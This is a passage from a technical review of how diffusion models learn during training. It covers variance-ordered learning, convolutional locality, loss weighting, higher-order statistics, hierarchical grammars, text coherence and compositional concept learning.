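The linear theory is close to right on the artificial data, even for a deep nonlinear network. The ordering is still clear on faces but much weaker. A tenfold drop in variance multiplies the learning time by about 3 for directions that gain variance and by about 2.2 for those that lose it, compared with 10 in the theory. Early samples from the fully connected network are noisy but already show the contours of a face. Wang and Pehlevan saw the same ordering on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and animal faces.

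Unlike a fully connected network, a U-Net produces no facial contours early in training, only small patches that are consistent with their immediate surroundings. The directions that gain variance all rise together, and those that lose it fall together somewhat later. Practically all image diffusion models were U-Nets for several years, so "coarse first" is a safer description of fully connected networks than of most image diffusion models from that period.

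### Why convolutional networks are an exception

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Reusing the weights at every position speeds up learning but does not by itself remove the order in which the model learns structure. For a linear filter as wide as the image, Wang and Pehlevan prove that the model learns every direction faster by the same factor, the number of positions. The directions in this case are waves of different frequencies, and the model still learns those with high variance first.

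Small filters change more than the speed. A 3-by-3 filter has far fewer weights than a photograph has directions, so adjusting any one weight alters many directions at once. The filter's own weights still converge in order of variance, but the variances that matter are those of small patches rather than those of whole images. Wang and Pehlevan simulated linear filters of several sizes on the face photographs and fitted the same exponents:

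| Filter width in pixels | α, directions gaining variance | α, directions losing variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.21 |
| 5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A negative exponent means that directions with less variance emerge earlier. With a width of 7, the ordering among directions that gain variance disappears, and with a width of 3 it reverses. Practical U-Nets rely heavily on 3-by-3 filters, which may partly explain why their exponents are near zero.

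Filter size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of channels also matters. Each layer of a convolutional network produces several filtered versions of the image, called channels. Convolutional networks with 4 channels learned slowly and showed a strong ordering, while those with 128 learned nearly all directions at once. Depth made little difference. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that the ordering depends on the ratio of the network's channels to the input's channels. A colour photograph has 3 input channels, but some newer models work on compressed images with 64 to 768, so their ratio is much smaller and the ordering could return. Wang and Pehlevan have not tested this on such models.

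A separate line of work describes what a convolutional network learns by the end of training. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the exact formula that copies the training set and add two restrictions. Each output pixel may depend only on a small patch of the noisy image around it, and the rule must be the same at every position. The best denoiser under these restrictions has a familiar form. For the pixel at position p, with Pₚ the noisy patch around it,

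D(x, σ) at p = Σⱼ wⱼ · (centre pixel of training patch j), with wⱼ proportional to exp(−‖Pₚ − patch j‖²/2σ²)

The sum runs over every patch in every training image, so the weighted average of whole images becomes a weighted average of patches, and distant parts of the picture can draw on different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if generation converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch most similar to its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact formula for whole images can return only those two. The version with 3-by-3 patches allows any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and the number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

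The theory predicts individual images, not just averages. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. For one type of convolutional network, the median r² (the share of pixel variation the formula accounts for) was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four datasets. They had to make one adjustment, setting the patch size at each noise level to match the network's, which was large under heavy noise and shrank as the noise fell. The formula also partly predicted the images from a U-Net with attention layers, which link distant parts of an image directly. The median r² there was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact copying formula.

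Lukoianov and colleagues reported in 2025 that this locality comes mainly from correlations in the training data rather than from the network, a result that *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) summarizes and builds on. Lukoianov and colleagues' denoiser, which *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) writes out, also compares parts of the noisy image with parts of the training images, but it uses the best linear denoiser to choose which pixels to compare. That linear denoiser is a matrix that multiplies each direction by λ/(λ + σ²). At low noise these factors are all close to 1, so the matrix changes almost nothing and each pixel depends mostly on itself. At high noise only the broad, high-variance patterns survive, and each pixel depends on a wide area. The patch size that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure in a network would then follow from the covariance of the data.

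This reply is convincing about finished denoisers but does not explain the order in which the U-Net learns. The fully connected network and the U-Net trained on the same face photographs, and so on the same covariance, but only the fully connected one learned in order of variance. The difference must come from the networks or the way they train. Wang and Pehlevan also found that a linear filter over small patches approximates the U-Net well early in training, which again suggests that the convolutional layers are responsible. Even if correlations in the data determine which pixels are worth using in the end, the filters determine which ones a network can use early in training.

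### Loss weights and prediction targets

So far the order has been between directions at a given noise level. There is also an order between noise levels, and a designer can change it by changing the loss. Besides the clean image x₀ or the noise z, a network can predict the difference x₀ − z, known as the velocity, and the loss can use the units of any of the three. A change of units only reweights the noise levels. For a network that outputs the clean image, Kim gives these weights on the squared error:

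- 1 for a loss in clean-image units;
- 1/σ² for a loss in noise units;
- (1 + 1/σ)² for a loss in velocity units.

In the linear theory, weighting the loss at a given noise level multiplies the speed of learning at that level by the weight. The table applies this to a direction with λ = 0.1, again with 2η = 0.001, and lists the number of updates needed to halve the error in the learned weight. As in Kim, the noisy input is divided by 1 + σ to keep it at a reasonable size when σ is large.

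| Noise level σ | Clean-image units | Noise units | Velocity units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 | 83,800 | 690 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 630 |
| 0.1 | 7,600 | 76 | 63 |

A loss in clean-image units favours heavy noise, while a loss in noise units favours light noise. A velocity loss also favours light noise, but without neglecting heavy noise. In a real network, all noise levels share the same weights and common optimizers rescale their steps, so the differences between noise levels should be smaller than the loss alone would suggest. Marion and Wu found no clear pattern across noise levels in their runs.

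Separately from the units of the loss, the prediction target affects where training starts. At a fixed noise level, Wang and Pehlevan's linear theory gives the same learning speed for all three targets (clean image, noise and velocity), because the speed depends only on the variance of the input. But if a network outputs zero before training, its initial denoised estimate depends on the target. If the target is the clean image, the estimate is zero, which is nearly right under heavy noise. If the target is the noise, the estimate is the noisy input x itself, which is nearly right under light noise but very inaccurate under heavy noise. If the target is velocity, the estimate is x/(1 + σ), where σ is the noise level, and this is reasonable under both light and heavy noise.

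One of Kim's runs is consistent with this. A transformer (a network built from attention layers) that predicted noise on CIFAR-10 began with roughly 80 times the clean-image error of one that predicted clean images, but it caught up by epoch 200 of 500. This is only one run on one dataset, but it shows that a large early gap in error between prediction targets can be temporary.

Other gaps are permanent. Some transformers first compress each patch of the noisy image. Kim trained one that squeezed 768 numbers into 128, which discards at least 640 independent components of the noise. No later layer can recover them, so the average squared error in the predicted noise cannot fall below 640/768, or 0.833. The trained network's error was 0.834. Compression loses much less of a clean image, because clean images occupy far fewer dimensions than noise. More training would not help such a model, so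 a poor checkpoint does not mean that it is at an early stage.

In 2022, Deja and colleagues measured how much each of a model's 1,000 noise steps contributed to its training loss, which weighted light noise heavily. The lightest step alone accounted for 75 percent of the total, and the lightest 1 percent of steps for over 90 percent. The loss for the noisiest 90 percent of steps fell below a low threshold (0.01 in the paper's text, 0.001 in a caption) within the first 2 percent of training, or about 10,000 of 500,000 updates. This does not establish that the model learned heavy noise first, because a term can be small just because its weight is small, and Deja and colleagues did not compare these losses with the lowest attainable ones. They also found that when they gave the lightest step its own network, the loss on the other 999 steps settled at a lower value, which suggests that noise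 levels compete for a shared network's capacity.

Later weighting schemes are meant to keep any one noise level from dominating the loss. In 2023, Hang and colleagues proposed Min-SNR weighting, which caps the 1/σ² weight when the noise is light. Kim places this scheme between weighting all noise levels equally and measuring the loss in noise units. Karras and colleagues use a weight of 1/σ² plus a constant, so heavy noise always keeps some weight.

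The choice of loss units has a large effect on the finished images. For a U-Net that predicts velocity on CIFAR-10, Kim reports an FID of 12.51 with a loss in clean-image units, 1.68 in velocity units and 1.12 in noise units. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the figures are 43.11, 14.32 and 7.06. Kim attributes the differences to light noise levels, where textures and edges take shape and a loss in clean-image units has the least weight. This explanation is heuristic, and Kim reports exceptions. The ranking partly reverses on simple two-dimensional data, and for the compressed transformer that predicts clean images, the loss in noise units gave the worst FID. These experiments mostly measured models after training, so they are better evidence about what a network learned well than about the order in which it learned.

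### Wrong fingers and wrong letters

Image models are known for producing malformed letters and hands with too many fingers. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that stopping training early could cause these errors, because the coarse directions have converged by then but the fine ones, which finger joints and letter strokes depend on, have not. They did not test this, since their experiments measured variances rather than malformed details.

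The explanation seems plausible for smudged or wobbly letters, but there are good reasons to doubt it for extra fingers. The linear theory describes directions with the wrong amount of variance. Too little variance causes blur and too much causes grain. The early samples from the fully connected network were noisy, for example, and nearly all the directions analysed in it began with too much variance. But a sixth finger is usually well drawn, with no blur or grain. Matching every variance would not guarantee the right number of fingers either, because a count depends on relations between parts that variances do not capture. The coarse-to-fine ordering is also nearly absent in ordinary U-Nets, which still make errors of this kind.

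Kamb and Ganguli have a rival explanation that fits these errors better. Their networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, produced trousers with three legs, shirts with the wrong number of sleeves and shoes with two toes. The patch formula produced the same errors from the same starting noise. Late in generation, when the noise is light, each pixel depended on an area less than about 5 pixels wide. Two places further apart than that can both become trouser legs because neither directly affects the other. Training time isn't a variable in the formula, so on this explanation longer training would not remove the errors. Attention layers should reduce them by linking distant parts of the image, and the U-Net with attention often produced more coherent objects than the formula.

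The two explanations make different predictions, so researchers should be able to test them by training a model on hands, generating images from the same noise at many checkpoints, and counting the fingers with a probe. They would also measure the variance along the directions that best separate normal hands from malformed ones. If Wang and Pehlevan are right, the share of images with the wrong number of fingers should fall as these variances approach their targets. If the share levels off after the variances are correct, something else is responsible.

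Another test takes less compute because it needs only a finished model. Researchers can rescale the generated images along each direction until their variances match those of the training set, and then count the fingers again. A linear correction like this could remove grain or restore faint strokes. If the extra fingers remain, incorrect variances did not cause them. The most direct test would change one suspected cause at a time. For example, it could compare networks that differ in the maximum distance at which two pixels can influence each other, using checkpoints where their fine-scale variances are equally close to the target.

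## From simple correlations to parts and whole scenes

The mean and covariance of an image collection describe only the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together. Two collections can share both and still look nothing alike. For example, one can compute the mean and covariance of a set of photographs, then draw new images from the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with those values. The new images have the brightness and smoothness of photographs but no objects. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, used images like these to find out when a diffusion model starts to learn more than pairwise correlations.

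### A test with substitute images

The test works because a linear denoiser, whose loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, does equally well on photographs and on their Gaussian substitutes. A network that also uses edges or shapes should do better on the photographs, because the substitutes have neither.

The dataset of +1 and −1 from the first section is a small example. It has mean 0 and variance 1, so its substitute is the standard bell curve. The best linear denoiser multiplies its input by 1/(1 + σ²), and its loss is σ²/(1 + σ²) on both datasets. The exact formula, tanh(x/σ²), can do better on the two points:

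| Noise level σ | Best linear denoiser, on either dataset | Exact formula, on the two points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.001 |

Knowing that the data are two points helps a great deal under light noise but hardly at all under heavy noise, and it helps only on the two-point dataset. At σ = 0.3, the tanh formula, which assumes two points, has a loss of about 0.41 on the bell-curve substitute, five times that of the linear denoiser.

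Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net on grayscale CIFAR-10 and measured its loss on real test images and on two substitutes, one matching only the mean of the real images and the other matching both the mean and the covariance. At first the network did equally well on all three. Then its loss on the mean-only substitute stopped improving, while the other two losses kept falling together. After about 1,000 updates of 100 images each, the loss on real images fell below the loss on the covariance-matched substitute.

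They repeated the test on 100,000 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, converted to grayscale and reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. The loss curves were noisier but separated in the same order. Equal losses don't strictly prove that a network is using only pairwise correlations, since a nonlinear denoiser could reach the same loss by accident. But an accidental match is unlikely to last for 1,000 updates and recur across several random initializations.

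### Why higher-order structure takes longer

To explain the delay, Bardone and colleagues analysed artificial data in which only two directions, u and v, are special. Each example is a list of d numbers:

x₀ = √β_u · a · u + √β_v · b · v + z

Here, a is drawn from a bell curve, b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is random noise, and β_u and β_v set the strength of the two signals. The data vary more along u than along ordinary directions, so u can be found from the covariance. Along v, the noise is reduced just enough to keep the total variance at 1, so v cannot be found from the covariance. Only the shape of the distribution along v differs from that along ordinary directions. Bardone and colleagues compare u to a broad pattern of light and dark, and v to a small edge-like filter.

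The mean, variance and third cumulant of b are the same as those of a standard bell curve, so the lowest-order statistic that reveals v is the fourth cumulant. For a variable with mean 0, the fourth cumulant is E[b⁴] − 3(E[b²])². It is zero for a bell curve and 1 − 3 = −2 for a variable that is always +1 or −1.

The denoiser in this theory has a single unit. It estimates the score as

S(x) = −x − g(w·x) · w

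where g is a fixed nonlinear function and w is a list of d weights with total length 1. Learning v means turning w towards it. The overlap α = w·v measures progress, and for a random start in d dimensions it is only about 1/√d. Each update uses one new example and then rescales w to length 1. While α is small, the average change is

α(τ + 1) = α(τ) + η · c · α(τ)^(k*−1)

where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. The number k* is the diffusion information exponent. Roughly, it is the order of the lowest-order statistic that distinguishes the data from a bell curve and that also affects the gradient of the loss. To define it exactly, one expands two functions in Hermite polynomials, a series suited to bell-curve inputs: the density of the noisy data relative to a bell curve, and a function derived from g and the loss. Then k* is the smallest k for which the k-th coefficient of the density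 and the (k − 1)-th coefficient of the other function are both non-zero. For a direction visible in the covariance, k* is 2. For v, it is 4.

In a rough calculation with d = 100, the overlap starts near 0.1. An update adds about 0.1 · ηc to it when k* = 2, but only 0.001 · ηc when k* = 4. The learning rate η must also be smaller when k* = 4. A single example pushes w mostly in irrelevant directions, and rescaling w afterwards shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about η²d/2. For the gain to exceed this loss, η can be at most around 1/100 when k* = 2 and around 1/10,000 when k* = 4. Learning v therefore needs 10,000 times as many examples, because each step is a hundred times smaller and, for its size, adds a hundredth as much overlap.

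In general, the number of examples needed is about d^(k*−1). For d = 100, this is 10² examples for the covariance and 10⁶ for the fourth cumulant, up to constants and logarithms. Bardone and colleagues prove that this threshold is nearly sharp. The overlap stays near zero with far fewer examples and approaches 1 with slightly more.

This large gap depends on a and b being independent. If they tend to have the same sign, the data's coordinates along u and v have a nonzero covariance, √(β_u β_v) · E[ab]. Turning w towards u then also turns it towards v, even while its overlap with v is tiny. Bardone and colleagues prove that w can find both directions with slightly more than d examples, provided its initial overlaps with u and v have the same sign. Real images probably contain similar correlations. For example, the broad contrast between a bright sky and dark ground usually comes with a sharp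 horizon.

Without shared structure, the theory greatly overestimates how many examples real networks need. A grayscale CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,024 pixels, so the theory's d³ examples come to about a billion. Even a better algorithm, which could detect v with about d² examples, would need about a million, while the U-Net moved beyond pairwise correlations after about 100,000. Bardone and colleagues don't expect the timescales to match, because the U-Net has many layers and a different optimizer. Without the rescaling step, the one-unit denoiser's weights also shrink to zero for many choices of g, including the one that fits the data exactly. Networks with 100 units found v without rescaling, so wider networks don't seem to need it.

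The denoising task also encourages a network to keep learning after it has found the easy patterns, because the network has to reconstruct the whole image. In *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied artificial images with two patches, one containing a class pattern and the other random noise. They proved that a small denoiser learns both patches, in a ratio that varies smoothly with the number of examples and the strength of the pattern. A similar network trained as a classifier, which can succeed with one useful clue, switches sharply between learning almost only the pattern and almost only the noise.

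### How a model can learn parts and wholes

Cumulants describe how pixels vary together, but not how strokes form letters or letters form words. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, by Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, studies this hierarchical structure with an artificial grammar called the random hierarchy model. A sequence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with s symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible symbols. Each level has K possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has m alternative replacements, called synonyms. No two hidden symbols share a replacement.

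Suppose the hidden symbol A can become pq or rs, and B can become pr or sq. If a whole consists of A followed by B, the possible sequences are pqpr, pqsq, rspr and rssq. The pairs pq and rs have no letters in common, but the same pairs follow both, so a learner could infer that pq and rs are two forms of the same part. The word2vec method, published in 2013, learns which words have related meanings in much the same way, by predicting the words around them.

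Favero and colleagues propose that a diffusion model applies this idea one level at a time:

1. It learns which groups of s neighbouring visible symbols can occur. There are K · m of them, and they have no internal pattern to exploit, so this takes about K · m examples.
2. It picks up which symbols tend to occur near each group. Synonyms have the same neighbours on average.
3. It gives synonyms the same internal representation, which amounts to rewriting the sequence in hidden symbols at 1/s of its length.
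4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the shorter sequence.

Each level needs more data because the correlations get weaker. The correlation that reveals the rules at level ℓ has a typical size of 1/√(K³m^(ℓ+2)), while random fluctuations in N examples have a size of about 1/√(K²mN). The two are equal when

N ≈ K · m^(ℓ+1), for ℓ of 2 or more

As an example, take K = 10, m = 5, s = 2 and four levels of rules, which gives sequences of 16 symbols:

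| Rules | Approximate number of examples needed |
|---|---|
| Level 1 (pairs of symbols) | 50 |
| Level 2 (groups of 4) | 1,250 |
| Level 3 (groups of 8) | 6,250 |
| Level 4 (whole sequences) | 31,250 |

This grammar can produce about 300 billion sequences, so a model could learn all its rules from about one in ten million of them. A model trained on 2,000 examples should get groups of four right but fail to combine them into valid longer sequences.

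Favero and colleagues tested this on U-Nets by generating 1,024 sequences from each trained network and checking them against the rules at every level. The networks learned low-level rules first, both when the size of the training set varied and when every update used new examples. In a two-level grammar, the number of training examples needed for half the generated sequences to obey the top-level rules grew as m³, as predicted. The number needed by an explicit clustering algorithm based on the same correlations grew at the same rate.

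They also replaced parts of an input with synonyms and measured how much the networks' internal activations changed, relative to how much activations differ between two unrelated inputs. With more training data, the encoder layers became insensitive to these substitutions, starting at the lowest level. The networks' outputs began to follow the rules at one level once the networks had become insensitive to synonyms one level down. This is fairly direct evidence for the grouping mechanism.

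The theory assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as it can detect the relevant correlation, but Favero and colleagues prove a version of this only for the lowest level, using a linear model and one gradient step. Their U-Nets also matched the grammar unusually well, with one block per level and filters exactly s symbols wide. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) gives theoretical results for transformers, which have no such built-in match. Natural data may also contain shortcuts that the grammar lacks. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that the mix of training data determines whether language models learn hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

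### Longer coherence in text

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a masked diffusion model adds noise by replacing tokens with blanks. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them. The model generates text by starting with all blanks and filling them in over many steps.

Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with 165 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text and generated samples during training. After 100 million tokens, the output was incoherent, such as "who retains highly weapons batch floor despite". After a billion tokens, short phrases made sense but whole sentences still didn't: "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay." By the end of training, one sample was a long, nearly grammatical sentence that changed topic from a winter walk to a football match against Juventus.

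To quantify this, they measured how strongly tokens at a given distance depend on each other in the generated text. Until the model had trained on about 70 million tokens, they found no correlation above sampling noise, even between neighbouring tokens. Correlations then appeared at longer and longer distances as training went on. They also had the language model LLaMA-2-7B predict tokens in the generated text from contexts of different lengths. Longer contexts keep improving predictions in real text, but in the generated text the improvement levelled off at a certain context length, which was longer for later checkpoints.

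In *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar progression by splitting the loss according to how many tokens were visible. When all the tokens are hidden, the best prediction is how often each token occurs in the dataset. Their model had reached that optimum by update 10,000. Between then and update 1,000,000, predictions from very little context hardly improved, and most of the remaining improvement was on texts with more tokens visible.

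They also tested how much nearby tokens matter for learning. They chose one blank in a text, hid eight more tokens, and compared the weight changes produced by training on that blank before and after hiding them. When the eight tokens were within four positions of the blank, the cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.11. When they were spread over 128 positions on either side, it was 0.94. Most of the training signal therefore comes from close neighbours, which helps explain why models learn local coherence first.

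The pattern also appears in language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares them with n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it. During training, the language models' correlation with n-gram models peaks earlier for small n than for larger n.

### From patches to scenes in images

Favero and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, described earlier, used a classifier to measure samples and showed a similar progression. The model, a U-Net with attention layers, generated 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each of two sets with their similarity between the sets. It levelled off first at the classifier's early layers and then at successively deeper ones. Much of this happened before the data repeated. At update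 10,000, object-like parts had already appeared, and the model had trained on each image at most once.

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, examined the local stage in more detail by comparing networks with the patch formula from the previous section, in which each pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. They trained diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention on 10,000 images from each of four datasets. Both architectures can link distant pixels, but early in training the formula predicted the individual images they generated well when given the same starting noise. On CIFAR-10, the median r² fell from 0.90 at epoch 30 to 0.87 at epoch 400 for the U-Nets, and from 0.91 to 0.88 for the transformers. Over the same period, the transformers' samples changed from mosaics of plausible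 patches to images whose distant parts fitted together.

Hunt and colleagues chose the patch size at each noise level by testing it on held-out images, and their theory explains why the best size grows with the noise. At noise level σ, the information each pixel carries is proportional to 1/σ², so to carry the same amount, a patch needs an area proportional to σ² and thus a width proportional to σ. For photographs, this is close to the width over which the best linear denoiser averages. An early network can therefore produce a broad layout under heavy noise and plausible textures under light noise, but fail to make the parts of an object agree.

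### Coarse first or local first?

"Coarse first" and "local first" describe different properties of the data, so they don't conflict. "Coarse first" is about variance, since a linear denoiser learns a direction in a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the variance along that direction. "Local first" is about dependence, or how much one part of an image or text reveals about another. The dependence between a dog's head and its tail is strong, but it may barely show up in pixel correlations, because heads and tails come in many colours and poses. These variants correspond to synonyms in the grammar. A model has to recognize the variants as heads and tails before it can learn that heads and tails belong together.

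The two accounts make these predictions:

| What the model learns | If variance sets the order | If dependence sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| A bright sky above dark ground | Early | Early, if pixel correlations reveal it |
| The fine texture of fur | Late | Early |
| One head and four legs on each dog | No prediction, since variances don't determine it | Late |

Only the middle row shows a real conflict, and the architecture seems to matter most there. In Wang and Pehlevan's experiments, fully connected networks learned fine patterns late, while U-Nets showed almost no ordering by variance. The substitute-image test is consistent with both accounts because a Gaussian substitute preserves correlations between pixels at any distance, so a network can learn pairwise statistics in either order during its first 1,000 updates.

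Some observations fit neither account. Favero and colleagues' ImageNet samples first showed textures, then broad regions of colour, then object-like parts and finally whole scenes. If variance set the order, the colour regions should have come before the textures. The grammar predicts that parts come before scenes, but it has no stage in which broad, vague regions of colour appear before small, well-formed parts.

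Measurements of the later stages are also weak. The transformers' r² on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 0.03 while their images became visibly more coherent, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that such pixel-based measures miss much of the change. A new kind of substitute dataset might help, made by using the patch formula to generate mosaics that look right locally but not globally. Researchers could then track a network's denoising loss on mosaics and photographs. If the loss on photographs fell below the loss on mosaics, that would suggest the network had begun to learn how distant parts fit together.

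Hunt and colleagues found that the overall hue of generated images oscillated early in training, even though such a coarse feature should settle first. To steady it, they averaged the weights from the ends of five successive epochs and had the networks predict velocity. The linear theory may explain the oscillation without its assumption of tiny steps. Each update multiplies the error in a weight by 1 − 2η(σ² + λ). When 2η(σ² + λ) is 1.5, for example, this factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots its target at every update. As the learning rate increases, the directions with the largest variance overshoot first, and overall colour is likely to be one of them. This is only a possible explanation, because the optimizer that Hunt and colleagues used rescales its steps.

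## How models learn concepts and combine them

A text-to-image model often has to draw a combination of concepts that is missing from its training data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) shows that Stable Diffusion can produce lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when a prompt asks for a panda in a new colour, it changes the lighting or the background instead. Researchers can't easily tell which combinations a model has trained on when the data are photographs from the web, so they study the problem with simple drawings in which they control every concept.

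### Withholding combinations of shape, size and colour

Okawa and colleagues drew single objects that varied in three concepts: shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue), which gives eight classes. They trained a U-Net on large red circles and on the three classes that differ from them in one concept, which are large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The network received one number per concept instead of a caption, so a text encoder couldn't cause any errors. They then used probes to identify the shape, size and colour of the objects in the images the network generated for each class.

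The concept distance of a class is the number of concepts in which it differs from the nearest training class. A small blue circle has distance 1 because changing its colour gives a small red circle, which is a training class, while a small blue triangle has distance 2. The model learned classes with smaller distances first. By epoch 4 it produced rough shapes and sizes, but until about epoch 10 it was strongly biased towards red, the colour of three of the four training classes. Blue objects at distance 1 appeared around epoch 20 and small blue triangles around epoch 40.

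The order held when the researchers added background colour as a fourth concept. It mostly held on the CelebA face photographs, with gender, hair colour and smiling as the concepts. In CelebA, one withheld class came before the training classes, and Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the data.

### Why gradual progress can look sudden

The model's accuracy on small blue triangles stayed low for a long time and then jumped. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. An image of a small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, size and colour are all correct. If a model gets each concept right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all three right with probability q³:

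| Accuracy on each concept | Accuracy on all three |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |

Raising the accuracy on each of the three concepts from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.22 to the combined accuracy, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.39. The average of the three accuracies would rise by 0.2 each time.

The multiplicative pattern comes partly from the measurement, because Okawa and colleagues define accuracy as the product of the three probes' probabilities. This is reasonable because a small red triangle is wrong if the prompt asked for a small blue one. But in their curves for the separate concepts, colour lagged well behind shape and size, so much of the jump in accuracy seems to come from the late improvement in colour rather than from all three improving together.

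They also give a formula for how long combinations should take. Suppose the model has probability p of acquiring each ability at any update and never loses one. The probability that it has all n abilities by update τ is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^τ)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the model has an even chance of having one ability after about 690 updates, three after about 1,580 and ten after about 2,700. Ten abilities take only about four times as long as one, so the number of combinations a model can draw should grow very quickly once it starts to acquire separate abilities.

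This formula assumes that the abilities develop independently, an assumption that fails when concepts are correlated in the training data. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training set were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Fine-tuning it on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and fine-tuning it on small circles overwrote what it had learned before.

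### Concept signal and the speed of learning

Colour was the last concept learned in that experiment, but it can also be the first. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested it on small blue ones. They varied how different the two colours and the two sizes were.

Their measure of this difference is the concept signal. If G is the process that turns a list of concept values z into an image, the signal of concept i is

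sᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

or how much the image changes when that concept changes. For example, take red as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue as (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) in red, green and blue light. Changing the colour then moves each pixel of the object by √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.13. With the duller pair (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the move is 0.28, so the signal is a quarter as strong.

Park and colleagues measured learning speed as the inverse of the number of updates needed to reach 80 percent accuracy on the withheld class. The model learned colour faster as the colour contrast grew, and size faster as the size difference grew. By changing the contrast, they could reverse which concept the model learned first, probably because a wrong colour adds more squared error to the loss when the two colours are far apart.

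How often a concept occurs in the training set also affects whether a model learns it. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles, about 10 were enough for the model to start changing colours. It learned to change shapes only once the number of large red triangles had passed a clear threshold.

### A detour through the nearest training class

Park and colleagues follow learning in more detail by plotting each checkpoint's output in what they call concept space, which has one axis per concept. The averaged probe readings for the images give a coordinate between 0 and 1 on each axis. If red and large are 0, and blue and small are 1, the correct output for "small blue circle" is at (1, 1).

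The path to that point bends. If colour has the stronger signal, the model first responds to the request with large blue circles, near (1, 0). If size does, it first responds with small red ones, near (0, 1). An early checkpoint therefore gets the concept with the stronger signal right, but otherwise produces the nearest class it has trained on. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, though it doesn't necessarily involve copying a particular image. The path then turns sharply towards (1, 1). Neither the loss curve nor the accuracy curve shows when this happens.

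They reproduce these paths with an equation whose target shifts from the nearest training class to the requested one along an S-shaped curve. Because they assume this shift, the equation describes the turn but doesn't explain it. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derive similar paths from the training process itself.

They replace images with points. Each of n concepts has its own axis, and its training examples form a cluster centred on that axis at distance μ from the origin, with spread v. The distance stands for concept signal and the spread for the variety of examples. The network has to reproduce its input, and it is tested on a point that combines all the cluster centres. With two concepts, the clusters lie around (μ₁, 0) and (0, μ₂), and the test point is (μ₁, μ₂).

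For a one-layer network that starts near zero, the output for concept k at the test point is

μₖ · (1 − exp(−aₖτ)), with aₖ = vₖ² + μₖ²/n

If μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 and both spreads are 0.05, then a₁ is about 2 and a₂ about 0.5, so the network learns the stronger concept four times as fast. Since aₖ is the mean squared value of the data along axis k, this result closely resembles Wang and Pehlevan's finding that linear denoisers learn high-variance directions first. It explains the order of learning but not any reversal, because both outputs rise steadily.

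Reversals appear when the network has two layers. Yang and colleagues study a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W = UUᵀ, where training adjusts U. The correct W has ones on the diagonal, so each concept passes through unchanged. Its other entries, which would mix one concept into another, are zero. While all entries are small, wᵢⱼ grows at the rate aᵢ + aⱼ. In the example, w₁₁ grows at rate 4, the mixing entry w₁₂ at 2.5 and w₂₂ at only 1.

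The output for concept 2 at the test point is w₁₂μ₁ + w₂₂μ₂. If w₁₂ happens to start out positive, its growth raises this output, and the network appears to be learning the combination. But as w₁₁ grows, it starts to suppress w₁₂. While w₂₂ is still negligible,

dw₁₂/dτ = w₁₂ · [(a₁ + a₂) − ½w₁₁(3a₁ + a₂)]

The bracket turns negative once w₁₁ exceeds 2(a₁ + a₂)/(3a₁ + a₂), which is 0.77 here. The mixing entry then shrinks, the output for concept 2 drops, and the test error rises until w₂₂ has grown enough to replace the mixing entry's contribution. The error on the new combination therefore falls, rises and falls again, although the training loss never rises.

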